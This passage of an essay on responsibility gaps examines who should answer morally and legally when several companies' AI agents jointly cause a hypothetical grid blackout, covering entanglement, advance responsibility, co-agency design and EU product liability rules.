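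An electricity company is closely entangled with its own agents, because it chose them, put them to work and profits from them. It could object that its three disconnections were harmless without the others. But if three children from different families jumped on an old bench that could hold only one child, and it broke, we would expect all the parents to apologise and help pay for it. We would expect this even of a mother who correctly said that the bench would have broken without her son.

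This is the best answer so far to the worry about holding no one responsible. It lets us say that nobody is to blame for the blackout while still recognizing that the companies were involved. They owe the families an apology, an explanation and help. Like the parents' apology, theirs would have to be for something they were involved in, not something they did wrong.

The account's weakness is that entanglement is hard to measure. Goetze admits this and warns that people can demand too much, as when they expected Muslims in general to answer for the attacks of 11 September 2001. Gogoshin adds that taking responsibility is easier for the privileged, which is another reason to expect it of the companies rather than their operators.

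Someone could also take responsibility beforehand. Gogoshin reports a proposal by Champagne and Tonkens that a high-ranking person could agree in advance to be responsible for whatever a military's autonomous robots do. If a director at one of the electricity companies did this for the grid, the families would know whom to ask, and she would have a strong motive to look for dangers. But her promise would not make her guilty, so if she took every precaution and the power still failed, punishing her would make her a scapegoat, even though she had volunteered.

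*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* recommends something similar for cases such as a radiologist who defers to an AI system without being able to know whether it is right. She would take on the responsibility that would otherwise go unassigned. But she knows she is taking a chance on the system, whereas the grid operators did not know they were taking a chance on nine agents at once.

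### Designing for responsibility

In *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, Kropp and Renner (2026) use "co-agency" to mean action that people and machines produce together. Their example, which condenses observations from two research projects, is Noah, a boy who washes his hands compulsively. He tries a wristband that monitors his heart rate and skin, and nudges him when his stress rises so that he can use what he has learned in therapy. The nudges also show him and his family which situations upset him. If they start avoiding those situations, the wristband may make his anxiety worse, even though it works as intended and everyone meant well.

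Kropp and Renner conclude that we cannot attribute responsibility to individual people or machines, because it arises within the whole network. This seems too strong, because they also point out that somebody other than the AI always authorises its introduction. If a clinic authorised the wristband, we can ask whether it should have.

Kropp and Renner's practical advice is more useful. Their seven guidelines include keeping a system open to revision, checking how it behaves when its surroundings change, and mapping its interactions with everything it is connected to. Such a map might have shown that all nine grid agents would react to the same signal. But none of the guidelines covers who should draw the map when three companies share a grid and none is in charge. Kropp and Renner see the danger that everyone in a network will assume somebody else is taking responsibility, and they do not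 claim to have a definitive answer. On the grid, a regulator could draw the map or order the companies to do it together.

This is advice about preventing harm. Someone who ignored it might be to blame later, but we cannot use it to decide whom to blame for a blackout that happened before anyone had thought of drawing a map.

### Liability without fault

The law has long made people pay for harm that was not their fault. It does this in several ways, which would have different results on the grid.

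Strict liability applies even to people who took care. It is common for dangerous activities, such as using explosives, and sometimes covers animals. A farmer may have to pay for damage his cows do in a neighbour's field, however good his fences are. Parliament could make electricity companies strictly liable for harm that their AI agents cause. The families would then not have to prove that the companies should have compared their records.

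They would still have to prove that a company caused the deaths, which is difficult under the but-for test. Courts sometimes relax that test. For example, when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, American courts have held someone who started one of the fires liable. A new law could avoid the problem by holding liable any company whose agents took part in the disconnection.

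Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong, as an employer often does for an employee's. If a grid operator had ignored a warning, his company would probably be liable. But if no operator did anything wrong, the company has no wrong to pay for. Treating the AI agents like employees would not help much either, because an employee who disconnected equipment to protect it would not have been careless.

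*The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* points out that vicarious liability is also hard to arrange when the key people belong to different organisations. Its example is automated cars, which often come from networks of developers with no clear hierarchy. On the grid, each company could be liable for its own operator, but none has authority over the other two.

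If all three companies are liable, joint and several liability lets the families collect everything they are owed from any one of them, which can then ask the others to contribute. If one company is bankrupt, the other two pay its share.

This can be hard on a minor contributor. If the hospital with one agent were also liable and the three companies were all bankrupt, the hospital might have to pay all the damages. But a defendant who pays more than its share can try to recover the money from the others. If we blame the hospital for the whole blackout, as Floridi's default might, it can't ask the companies to take some of the blame.

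Goetze objects that strict liability "solves the wrong problem", because it determines who must pay but not whether that person did anything wrong or how we should treat her. The objection is fair if strict liability is offered as a theory of blame. But the families need the money whether or not anyone is to blame, and we can pay them without pretending that someone is.

### The EU directives

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault. It expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and earlier products remain under the old rules.

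If the grid were in the EU and its agents were new enough, the directive would mainly affect the developers who made the agents. An electricity company that only bought and ran them would usually not count as a manufacturer, though one that built agents for its own use would. If several manufacturers were liable for the same harm, their liability would be joint and several.

The families would still have to show that the agents were defective, although a court can presume this in some cases where the technology makes it too hard to prove. Each agent acted sensibly by disconnecting, so the defect would have to lie in how it behaved alongside the others. The directive requires courts to consider the reasonably foreseeable effects on a product of other products that people can be expected to use with it. Liability therefore depends partly on what somebody could have foreseen, even under a rule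 that does not require fault.

Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though countries may limit it. The defence would probably fail if comparing three sets of records would have revealed the danger.

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, for cases where the victim claims that somebody was at fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and sometimes presume that a defendant's fault had led to what the system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement, and it withdrew it later that year. People who want to sue a company for using AI carelessly still depend largely on national law. The proposal would have helped the families only if a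 company had been at fault, in which case they would also have had someone to blame.
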